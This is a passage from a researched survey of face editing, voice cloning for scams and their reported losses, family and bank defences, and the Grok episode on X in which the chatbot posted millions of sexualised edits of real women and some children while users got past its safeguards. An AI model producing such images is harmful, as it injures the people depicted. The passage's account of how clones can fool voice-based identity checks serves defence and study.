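Most edited smiles and glasses looked artificial to evaluators, who accepted between 87 and 93 per cent of genuine photographs as real. An earlier system did much worse, with at most 22.9 per cent of its edits judged real.

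Correlated attributes cause another problem for this objective. If older people in the training pictures wear glasses more often, apparent age helps to predict the glasses label. A code that does not help the discriminator predict that label must therefore also lose some information about age. The decoder can partly make up for the loss by estimating age from the label, but then adding glasses would also make the face look older.

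### Moving along a direction in a generator

A different method leaves the generator unchanged and edits its input. A face-generating GAN turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, searched the space of these lists for directions that correspond to recognisable attributes.

They generated 500,000 faces, and a separate network scored each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They then used most of these faces to fit a flat boundary between the two groups' lists. The boundary's *normal*, n, is the direction at right angles to it, scaled to length 1. To edit a face, they computed

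z′ = z + αn

and gave z′ to the generator. A positive α adds the attribute, a negative α removes it, and a larger value makes a stronger change. The boundaries classified more than 95 per cent of held-out extreme faces correctly, but only 75 to 90 per cent of all the generated faces, which include many ambiguous cases.

Directions for different attributes can overlap. The cosine was 0.38 between the age and glasses directions and 0.52 between the gender and glasses directions, so adding glasses also tended to make a face look older and more male. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, in which older men wore glasses more often. The pose and smile directions were almost at right angles to the others.

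Simple arithmetic can remove the overlap. Suppose z has only two numbers, the glasses direction is n₁ = (0.8, 0.6), and the age direction is n₂ = (0, 1). Moving two units along n₁ adds (1.6, 1.2) to z. The second number measures movement along the age direction, so the edit adds glasses and also raises the age score by 1.2.

The dot product n₁ · n₂ = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 measures how much of the glasses direction is also age. Subtracting that part gives

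n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂ = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

Moving z along the corrected direction, (0.8, 0), leaves the age score unchanged, but z has to move 2.5 units instead of 2 to add glasses as strongly as before. With the measured cosine of 0.38, the extra distance would be only about 8 per cent.

Shen and colleagues found no direction for identity and did not hold it constant, so an edit preserves the person's features only if it is small enough. When they moved z more than about five units from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person.

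The correction also depends on finding the right directions. In one of the two input spaces of StyleGAN, a later generator, the age direction that Shen and colleagues found already included glasses, but it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, so the subtraction removed almost nothing. Orthogonal directions can therefore still mix familiar attributes. The journal version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), also notes that projection can hardly separate two attributes that share the same subspace. If n₁ and n₂ were identical, the subtraction would leave a direction of length zero.

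To edit a real photograph, the user first has to find a list of numbers from which the generator reproduces it. This step can change the person in the picture before any edit begins. The older of two generators reconstructed photographs poorly and tended to give Asian people Western faces. StyleGAN reproduced real faces much better.

### Editing a photograph by written request

Many people now edit photographs by typing a request to a general image model. Most of these models developed from diffusion models. To make a picture of a particular person, the model needs information about that person's face, which developers supply in several ways.

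*Personalisation by fine-tuning* trains a model further on a few photographs of one person, so that its weights encode the person's appearance. The resulting model resembles the decoder for person B in the original face swap, except that it can also draw almost anything else. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) proposes a defence against such copying and tests it with four photographs per person. It compares every generated face with all four and averages the similarities, so that the score does not depend on a single reference picture.

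An *image-prompt adapter* is a small add-on network that turns a reference picture into an extra input for an existing model. Like the embedding method in face swapping, it needs no new training for each person. One diffusion system in Li and colleagues' survey leaves the main model unchanged and uses a separate encoder for identity and other components for pose, expression and attributes. It had the second-highest ID retrieval rate, 95.5 per cent, but its pose error of 4.4 was about twice the lowest.

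*Instruction-based editors* take a photograph and a request such as "make the hair red". They have to make the requested change while keeping the rest of the picture the same. An older technique shows why this is difficult. It mixes the photograph with noise, then removes the noise guided by a new text prompt. Adding a little noise keeps most of the photograph intact but allows only small changes. Adding more gives the text more influence but destroys details that identify the person, which the model replaces with plausible ones.

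*When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) measured how well edits preserve identity in pictures of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In three text-guided editing methods, stronger edits preserved less of the eye's identity, and even minor edits could cause a large loss. When the researchers tuned the noise-based method to maximise editing success, human readers judged the result to be a different eye more often than the same one. A weaker setting preserved identity considerably better, with little loss of realism or editing success.

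A model with no explicit record of a person's identity can also show that person inconsistently from picture to picture. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) tested an editor that received a photograph, a requested change to the person's appearance and a new scene all at once. The editor applied the change differently from scene to scene. Applying the change first and then using the edited picture for every scene made the person look more consistent, but when the first edit failed, the error carried over to every picture.

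### Measuring whether the person stayed the same

Some researchers ask an AI model to rate edits. In *From Plans to Pixels* (2026), a model scores "identity preservation" from 1 to 5. The score covers both the person's core identity and the parts of the picture that should not have changed. Most studies of faces use embeddings instead.

The largest such study is Nair, Pandit and Kerner's *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026). They used six editors to apply sequences of four edits to about 1,000 photographs of celebrities, producing about a million images. The edits changed hair, glasses, hats or head direction. After each edit, they compared the face with reference photographs of the same celebrity and kept the highest similarity score. They averaged the percentage drop from the starting score over the four edits. If a face started at 0.96 and scored 0.80,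 0.72, 0.65 and 0.60 after the four edits, the average drop would be 28 per cent.

For most editors, the average drop in similarity was between 22 and 33 per cent. The smallest was 22.3 per cent, for Google's Nano Banana on one of the two photograph collections, and the largest was above 80 per cent, for Flux-Dev on both. Editors usually preserved the face best when changing hair and worst when turning the head. Some of the drop may come from the test, which used only photographs that started with a similarity above 0.95 in one collection and 0.85 in the other. Each photograph therefore had a very close match among the references, and even a perfect picture of the same person looking left could score lower.

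The editors also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. When asked for a bob, several also turned the hair brown or straightened curls. Nair and colleagues attribute these changes to correlations learned from the training data, as with age and glasses in Shen and colleagues' generator. All the editors made more unrequested changes to pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men, and most made more to pictures of older people. An AI model counted the changes and agreed with human annotators about 80 per cent of the time, so the totals are uncertain.

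Editors released since then still make unrequested changes. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) asked five current commercial editors to preview a facelift or a nose operation on synthetic faces of eight identities. Each editor made only one attempt per request. The identity score is the cosine similarity between the face embeddings before and after the edit. The last two columns show the average colour change in the part of the face named in the request.

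| Editor | Identity score | Change in jaw and neck (facelift) | Change in nose (nose operation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 | 0.862 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 0.842 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.803 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 0.777 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 0.761 | 6.8 | 8.5 |

FLUX 3 had the highest identity score partly because it returned the facelift pictures almost unchanged. The editors that changed the pictures most had the lowest scores, and all eight pictures that scored below 0.6 showed nose operations. A nose is part of a person's identity, so a low score can also mean that the editor did what the user asked. An identity score is useful only alongside a measure of whether the edit happened.

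Several editors also smoothed the forehead or altered the eyes when the request concerned only the jaw. Ilyosbekov fixed this outside the model by pasting the edited region back onto the original photograph:

output = x(1 − w) + e · w

where x is the original, e is the edited picture, and w runs from 0 outside the region to 1 inside it. This is the same kind of weighted blend as in FaceShifter, applied to finished pixels instead of codes. It cut the median colour change in the protected part of the face from 3.14 to 0.04 and kept most of the requested change. Face swappers based on *inpainting* use a related idea inside the model, by keeping the surroundings and regenerating only the face.

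### Recovered and invented content

A mask shows where a picture changed, but not where the new content came from. Some edits recombine features of the input pictures. A face swap, for example, takes the identity from one photograph and the pose, light and background from another. In other edits, the model generates content that was in none of the input pictures, using patterns from its training data.

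Many edits have to generate details that the source photograph doesn't show. If the source photograph shows a closed mouth and the target person is laughing, the swap needs teeth, which the embedding may not describe either. Turning a head reveals a side of the face that the camera never recorded. Nair and colleagues left earrings out of their test because adding one to a hidden ear would require the editor to generate the ear. Lample and colleagues describe changing a person's apparent gender as producing a "hypothetical twin". Because that twin doesn't exist, no photograph can show whether the result is right.

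A good generator produces both kinds of content at the same quality, so realism does not help to tell them apart. Ilyosbekov therefore warns against showing a surgical preview to a patient as a predicted outcome. The model generates the new jaw from what it learned about jaws and has no information about how that patient would heal.

Suppose identical twins are photographed in the same clothes, pose and light, so that the two pictures match pixel for pixel, but one twin has a scar under her sleeve. An editing model asked to shorten the sleeves would receive the same input in both cases and produce the same range of outputs, so the arm it drew could not reveal which twin had the scar. The same holds for any detail that the photograph hides, unless the model has other pictures of the person, for example from its training.

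A synthetic nude made from an ordinary photograph therefore reveals nothing about what the person's clothes covered. The model keeps the face, and perhaps the outline and posture visible in the photograph, and generates the rest. The popular description of such software as removing clothes is wrong. But because the face is still the person's own, other people can recognise her, and they may believe the body is hers too.

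## Impersonation with cloned voices

To pass for a real speaker, a cloned voice has to sound human and sound like that particular person. A stock voice from a commercial service may sound human but resemble nobody the listener knows, while a crude copy of a friend's voice may be recognisable but sound artificial. Researchers therefore test identity and naturalness separately.

### Whether a clone sounds like the person

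In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid report that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Listeners correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a much larger test of identity. They asked 1,290 listeners whether the two recordings in a pair came from the same speaker, and collected 124,876 answers. The voices belonged to 100 public figures who speak American English. Tang and Groh made each clone by giving a commercial system one genuine recording of the person and using it to generate a new sentence in that voice.

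| Second recording in the pair | "Same speaker" answers |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else | 26% |
| A clone of someone else | 27% |

Clones scored only ten points lower than genuine recordings, because listeners also rejected 31 per cent of the genuine pairs from different recordings. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people often hear one speaker as two, especially when they don't know the voice. The 59 per cent here can't be compared directly with the 80 per cent in the study by Barrington and colleagues, because the two studies used different voices and clones, and a score for clones means little without the score for genuine recordings in the same test.

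The "someone else" in the table was always a person of the same gender and a similar age and accent, so 26 per cent is a demanding baseline. Listeners were 2.3 times as likely to answer "same" for a clone as for another real person, and 2.7 times as likely for a second genuine recording of the same speaker.

Some clones were much better than others. Each clone received about ten answers. The majority answer was "different" for 26 per cent of the clones, and the vote was tied for another 16 per cent. A fraudster who knows the target's voice could generate several versions and use the best one, so the average may understate the risk.

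Tang and Groh also blended pairs of cloned voices in varying proportions. When at most a tenth of the blend came from the person in question, listeners answered "same" 24 per cent of the time. That rose to 37 per cent for a roughly equal blend and 50 per cent when more than nine-tenths came from that person. Because the rise was gradual, even a poor copy will convince some people.

Neural networks tend to score cloned voices as more similar to the original speaker than people do. Tang and Groh used genuine recordings to work out how often listeners say two voices are the same at each level of similarity measured by a network. When synthetic recordings had high similarity scores, listeners said "same" less often than this relationship predicted. The pattern held for all eleven networks tested, so similarity scores in cloning studies probably overstate how much a clone sounds like the person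 to listeners. Using a network that recognises speakers more accurately doesn't fix this. The network whose scores best matched listeners' judgments had an equal error rate of 12 per cent, and several networks with rates below 2 per cent matched them no better.

### Whether a clone sounds human

Studies of naturalness give varied results, but none are reassuring. Sun and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which listeners spotted 73 per cent of fake recordings, and did equally well in English and Mandarin. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

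For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote opening lines for four scam calls, covering bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Human speakers and a commercial speech generator each delivered every script in both a calm and an urgent tone, producing 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The AI voices were stock voices, so the study tested only whether listeners could tell a human from a machine.

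The 22 listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as reliably worse than guessing. The score was low at least partly because listeners could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would score 37.5 per cent on average.

A better measure is *sensitivity* (d′), which compares how often listeners label AI clips as AI with how often they label human clips as AI. It is zero when the two rates are equal, and here it was close to zero. The listeners could not tell the voices apart, but there is little reason to think they systematically mistook AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI.

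The listeners' most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones, and they were often confident when they were wrong. Many took pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs of a real person, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes still got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong.

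The result came from only two AI voices and two human speakers, so a different choice of voices could have changed it considerably. The studies also used different generators from different years, and only some tried to copy a particular person. Together they support the modest conclusion that an ordinary listener can't rely on the sound of a voice to recognise a machine.

### What a phone call changes

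Most listeners in these experiments did not know the voices they heard. In 78 per cent of the *VIPBench* answers, the listener had not picked the right name for the first speaker from a short list. A parent knows their child's voice well, which could make a clone easier or harder to detect. Familiarity makes people better at accepting that two different-sounding recordings come from one person, so a parent who has heard the child hoarse, tired and crying might accept a flawed clone. But the parent might instead notice a wrong rhythm or an unusual phrase. Neither study tested relatives, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

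A scam call also leads the listener to expect a particular person's voice. The screen may show a familiar name, and the caller describes an emergency that explains why the voice sounds strained. Unlike participants in an experiment, who know that some clips are fake, someone who answers the phone usually has no warning that the voice might be. Bhatti and colleagues cite research showing that people often comply with scam callers even after expressing doubts.

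An ordinary phone call can cut off the higher frequencies and compress the rest, which may hide flaws that are audible in a clean recording. But a real call lasts longer than 15 seconds and the caller has to answer questions, so the target has more chances to catch a mistake than a short clip offers. A laboratory error rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how often scams succeed.

### Reported losses

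The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the bureau's first annual cybercrime report with a separate section on AI. The report covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's reporting service for online crime. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, about 2 per cent of the total. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses.

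| Type of crime | Complaints that refer to AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
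| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

*Business email compromise* means tricking a company into making a payment, often by posing as an executive or supplier. Scammers can do this by phone as well as email. The confidence category includes *distress scams*, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, but the FBI does not specify how many of these cases involved a cloned voice.

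The FBI publishes no total for voice cloning. Impersonating a particular person is most central to business email compromise, confidence scams and government impersonation. Together, these account for $56 million, or 6 per cent of AI-related losses, including scams in which AI wrote only emails or dating profiles. Some investment fraud also uses fake voices of celebrities and executives, but the FBI gives no separate figure for it. Cloned voices on the phone therefore probably account for a small share of the $893 million in reported AI-related losses. The breakdown is also incomplete, because the listed types add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, leaving $95 million unaccounted for.

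The counts may be too low because victims may never learn that a voice was cloned, and many never report the crime. Investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion in total, and the FBI infers that many of them did not realise how far AI was involved. The gap between total losses and those linked to AI could also mean that most investment fraud did not depend on AI.

The counts may be too high because the FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint about a scam that advertised an AI trading program could be counted even if the criminals used no AI. Victims can also mistake a human impostor for a clone, just as listeners in the scam-call study often labelled human voices as AI. The label was new in 2025, so the report can't show whether the problem is growing.

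### Documented cases

In October 2026 the sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, warned residents that scammers were using a copy of an officer's voice to demand money. *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) describes the voice as a real deputy's. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) identifies the officer as Steve Moser and calls him the sheriff, but also quotes Chris Blackmon as sheriff. Blackmon said the scammers had also used Moser's picture. The scammers left a voicemail, so a recording may exist, but the published evidence for cloning is the sheriff's statement.

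Impersonation fraud does not need a cloned voice. *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* (Herbet, 2026) describes the return of a scam in which callers pose as officers and demand payment over arrest warrants or missed jury duty. Of the 32,424 complaints about government impersonation that the FBI received in 2025, only 260 mentioned AI. Cloning may make the story more convincing, especially to someone who knows the impersonated officer or can look up a video of them.

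Patton (2026), in *Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call*, describes a July 2026 call in Boone County, Missouri. The target's phone displayed their daughter's contact name and number. A voice like the daughter's said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and another voice then demanded money. The evidence is one resident's report to the sheriff's office. If that report is right, a familiar name on the screen does not prove who is calling.

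Criminals have also imitated national politicians and officials. Sun and colleagues cite robocalls that copied President Joe Biden's voice and targeted voters during the 2024 primary elections. The FBI warned about messages impersonating senior US officials in May 2025 and again in December, when the impersonation campaign was still going on. Its annual report lists the May warning under government impersonation but gives no figure for how many of the messages used a cloned voice.

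The largest loss was at Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's biggest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, which sent €95 million to foreign accounts. The main source is Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed people close to the matter. Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026) relays the details. In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received what looked like a WhatsApp message from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a major law firm then confirmed the request, and the chairman told the finance department to arrange the transfers. More than half of the money has since come back, but about €36 million is still missing.

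Cole's article and the headline of TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* both describe the use of a cloned voice. The fraud began with a text message, which a call in the cloned voice then appeared to confirm. The amount sent, about $108 million, was more than three times the total for AI-related business email compromise in the FBI's 2025 report, so a single case of this size can greatly change an annual total.

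### Voice as a password

Some banks confirm a customer's identity by voice. The system compares a speaker embedding of the call with one stored earlier and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. On this kind of measure, clones from three generators in the *TTSonic* comparison scored higher on average than genuine recordings. If a bank's system behaved the same way, any threshold low enough to accept most genuine customers would also accept most of those clones.

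Tang and Groh expect a bank system trained only on speaker labels to accept clones, including some that a human listener would hear as a different person. They did not attack a working bank system, and a bank may also check the phone number or run an automated detector on the audio. The comparison with *TTSonic* is also indirect, because its samples were cleaner than many phone calls.

Tang and Groh suggest adding a recogniser trained on human judgements, which could flag clones that people don't think sound like the customer. But in their data, listeners answered "different" for 41 per cent of clones and 31 per cent of genuine recordings, so a check that copied those answers exactly would reject clones and real customers at those rates. The check might still be useful for deciding when to ask for more proof.

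Customers also cannot change a stolen voice as they would a stolen password. Many people have already posted enough speech online for someone to clone their voice. Voice similarity is therefore weak evidence of identity and should not be enough on its own to authorise a payment.

But removing phone checks altogether can shut people out. Oommen and Sharma (2026) studied how blind people and people with low vision prove their identity to government services in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*. In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration stopped verifying identity by phone for many services. People had to verify their identity online with selfies and uploaded documents, or visit an office. Many blind people can't complete the online steps without help, and in 35 states more than a tenth of older people would have had to travel over 45 miles to an office. After protests, the agency exempted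 applications for disability benefits and Medicare.

### Call-backs and code words

A better defence for families is to check something that the scammer does not control. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. They asked what the participants did, or would do, about calls that imitated a relative. The researchers did not measure whether the participants' methods stopped scams.

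One common method was to ignore unknown callers and wait for a message, but participants said this made them miss important calls, such as urgent medical notifications. It also offers little protection against a cloned voice, since the Osceola scammers left their fake message on voicemail and the Boone County call appeared to come from a known number.

Calling the relative back is a stronger check. A scammer can fake the number on the screen, but a new call to the relative's usual number normally reaches the relative's own phone. The person has to hang up and use a number they already have, because the scammer may answer any number given during the call. This can fail if a criminal has moved the relative's phone number to another device, which is called *SIM swapping*. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with 22,364 that referred to AI.

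The participants worried most that they might not reach the relative. A scammer can make this more likely by claiming that the phone is broken or that the police have taken it. Families can prepare by agreeing on a second person to call and deciding in advance not to send money until someone has reached the relative or confirmed the story another way.

Many participants had agreed on a family code word. Cloning a person's voice does not give a scammer a secret that the family never recorded. A personal question can serve the same purpose. When a caller claimed to be her grandson, one participant said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. Questions are weaker if the answer is on social media, and a code word is no longer secret once someone says it to a scammer.

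LaRubbio and colleagues point out that a code word helps only if the person thinks to ask for it. This is the main weakness of advice to check *suspicious* calls, since a good clone may not arouse suspicion. A fixed rule of checking every unexpected request for money works better in principle, because it does not depend on how the voice sounds. It also means that a relative in real trouble does not have to sound like themselves to be believed.

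Companies can apply the same rule to payments, but they need to call the right person. At Fideuram, the chairman really did give the order to the finance department, so if staff had called the chairman to check, the chairman would have confirmed the fraudulent payment. A call to Intesa's chief executive, on a number the bank already had, could have exposed the fraud.

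## Image edits made without consent

A sexualised picture can harm the real person it shows even when every viewer knows that software made it, unlike a cloned voice on the phone, which does harm when the listener believes it. The best-measured episode of this kind began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and children. Grok's account posted millions of images within days.

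### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which runs the social network X, now both belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the final report of a five-month investigation, describes how image editing reached X. From about April 2025, users could tag the @Grok account under a post and ask it to edit a picture, and the result appeared in the public thread. In July, xAI installed a model that kept the edited face closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including those posted by other people. The button led to Grok's website, where users could edit the picture and download it or post it on X.

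Strangers could therefore edit each other's photographs for about eight months before the surge, and the button made this easier. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, report that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

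The companies told the Canadian investigators that they had begun looking into the problem on 28 December. The same day, @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. X limited image generation on the network to paying users on 9 January (8 January in the Times account). On 14 January it announced that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

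X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who had worked around their safeguards. This probably explains only some of the images. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, Grok typically refused to generate nudes but agreed to show people in revealing clothes. X did not announce a block on such edits until 14 January, so many users may have had no safeguard to work around.

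### Estimating the number of images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a campaigning nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier marked 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million gives about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute.

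The 65 per cent share comes from a sample of 20,000, so chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 images in either direction. Classifier mistakes matter more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95 per cent for its classifier, which combines the share of marked images that really are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the classifier marks. If false alarms and misses were equally common, they would cancel out. But the classifier could also get the same score if it missed nothing and was wrong about nearly one marked image in ten, in which case the true total would be about 2.7 million. If it instead raised no false alarms and missed nearly one sexualised image in ten, the true total would be about 3.3 million.

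The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, because the Center found only 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, which gives an estimate of 23,338. The count of a rare item typically varies between random samples by about its square root, here 10, and a 95 per cent range extends about twice that far in each direction. The range is therefore 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. It accounts only for chance variation between samples. Reviewers removed false positives by checking that each person was clearly under 18, but they could not recover images that the AI-assisted search missed.

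The 3 million images are not all nonconsensual. The Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not collect the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell edited photographs of real women from pictures of invented ones, or know whether the people shown had agreed. The estimate also covers only images posted on X. Pictures made on Grok's website or app stay private unless the user shares them, and xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had no reliable way to count the harmful ones. The number of nonconsensual images could therefore be above or below 3 million.

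Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. Their period was two days shorter than the Center's, but this explains little of the gap, because the Center's 65 per cent share would still give 2.9 million images over the shorter period. Most of the difference must come from what each count included, since the Times counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative.

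A third count, from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), mostly covers the days before the peak. The Canadian report also cites a later sample by the same nonprofit.

| Count | Dates | What it measured | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
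| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics, later sample | 13 to 14 January | People in minimal attire | About 10% |

In the first AI Forensics sample, 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Women in minimal attire therefore made up about 43 per cent of all the images, close to the Times figure despite the different dates and definitions. AI Forensics also reports that 2 per cent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the Center's 0.5 per cent. The two figures do not conflict, because AI Forensics counted all such images, sexualised or not, and used an AI model to judge ages.

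The later sample dates from after the restriction to paying users but mostly before X announced its ban on revealing edits. Most of the fall to 10 per cent therefore came before the announcement, although X may have switched on some of its new measures before announcing them.

Some early counts are hard to interpret. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh found 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, while the DeepLearning.AI newsletter gives up to 6,700 an hour for what appears to be the same analysis. The hourly figure fits later totals much better, since Grok posted an average of about 490,000 images a day at the height of the surge.

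For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, about 11 per person. The ratio between the forum's total and Grok's means little, because the forum's total counts videos made for a sexual forum, while Grok's counts still pictures, including some of people in swimwear. The Grok counts also don't include the number of people pictured.

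### What users could still find or make

Removal was slow even for sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of those in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. When X removed a post, the picture remained accessible at its direct web address.

The January limits applied to X, but Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. Engadget reported that Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores, although they had removed similar apps from other developers. Conger and colleagues found in late January that Grok on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

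Reports of failures continued through the year. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. The same week, Hutchinson's *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (2026) reported research showing that users could still make deepfake nudes. In September, Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) relayed a finding by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that Grok was still generating banned content. A test in which Grok produces a forbidden image shows that its safeguards have a gap, but not how often ordinary users find it, so these reports are compatible with a large fall in such images since early January.

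### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reported that the British media regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists inquiries in Brazil and California.

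The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that X Corp. and xAI had broken the federal privacy law for the private sector. It opened an investigation on 15 January and published final findings on 11 June, after the companies had replied to a preliminary version. It classed the complaints as well-founded and not resolved.

The companies argued that each user decides what to generate, so the user, not the company, collects and uses the personal information. They also argued that such use is personal or artistic and that they did not need anyone's consent. The commissioner's office replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, which made them accountable for what it did with people's pictures. The companies needed express consent because the images were sensitive, the people pictured would not have expected this use, and there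 was a real risk of serious harm, but they had no process for asking for consent.

The office accepted that the companies had since added several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown how well these worked. The companies promised quarterly reports and independent audits, according to the office's news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). They refused to suspend the tool in the meantime. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* quotes the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, as saying "I can't force them to do it". Current law gives his office no power to issue orders.

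On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia, both Democrats, filed separate lawsuits against SpaceX and related companies over Grok's generation of non-consensual sexual images. The suits allege that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for Grok, advertised a "spicy mode" and misled the public about safety, and that Grok can still make such images. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the states want court orders to stop the practices, civil penalties and the return of profits. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

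Both states rely on consumer protection law, so their claims depend largely on what the companies told their customers. The Office of the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* describes Virginians with X accounts as misled by false reassurances. If a stranger uploaded a photograph of a woman who has no account, she was not a misled customer, but a court order could still protect her.

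Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that SpaceX's AI division said the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to defeat its safeguards. The company said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards, and that classifiers now screen every request and check every output. Its reply refers to explicit images of real people and to sexual content involving minors, but the lawsuits and the published counts also cover adults in revealing clothes. A system that refused every explicit request could therefore still produce many of the images in dispute.

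Oregon also cites the CyberTipline, the US hotline to which companies report suspected child exploitation. In January 2026 xAI and X Corp. filed 220,234 reports, 88 per cent more than the 116,850 they had filed the month before. The increase is weak evidence about Grok's output, because the reports cover all suspected exploitation on the companies' services and better detection would also raise the number. According to the complaint, investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI submitted from 2025 onwards, because the others lacked necessary information.

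### Schools and politics

In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes for the research group AlgorithmWatch that nonconsensual AI images on X extend far beyond those made with Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into them.

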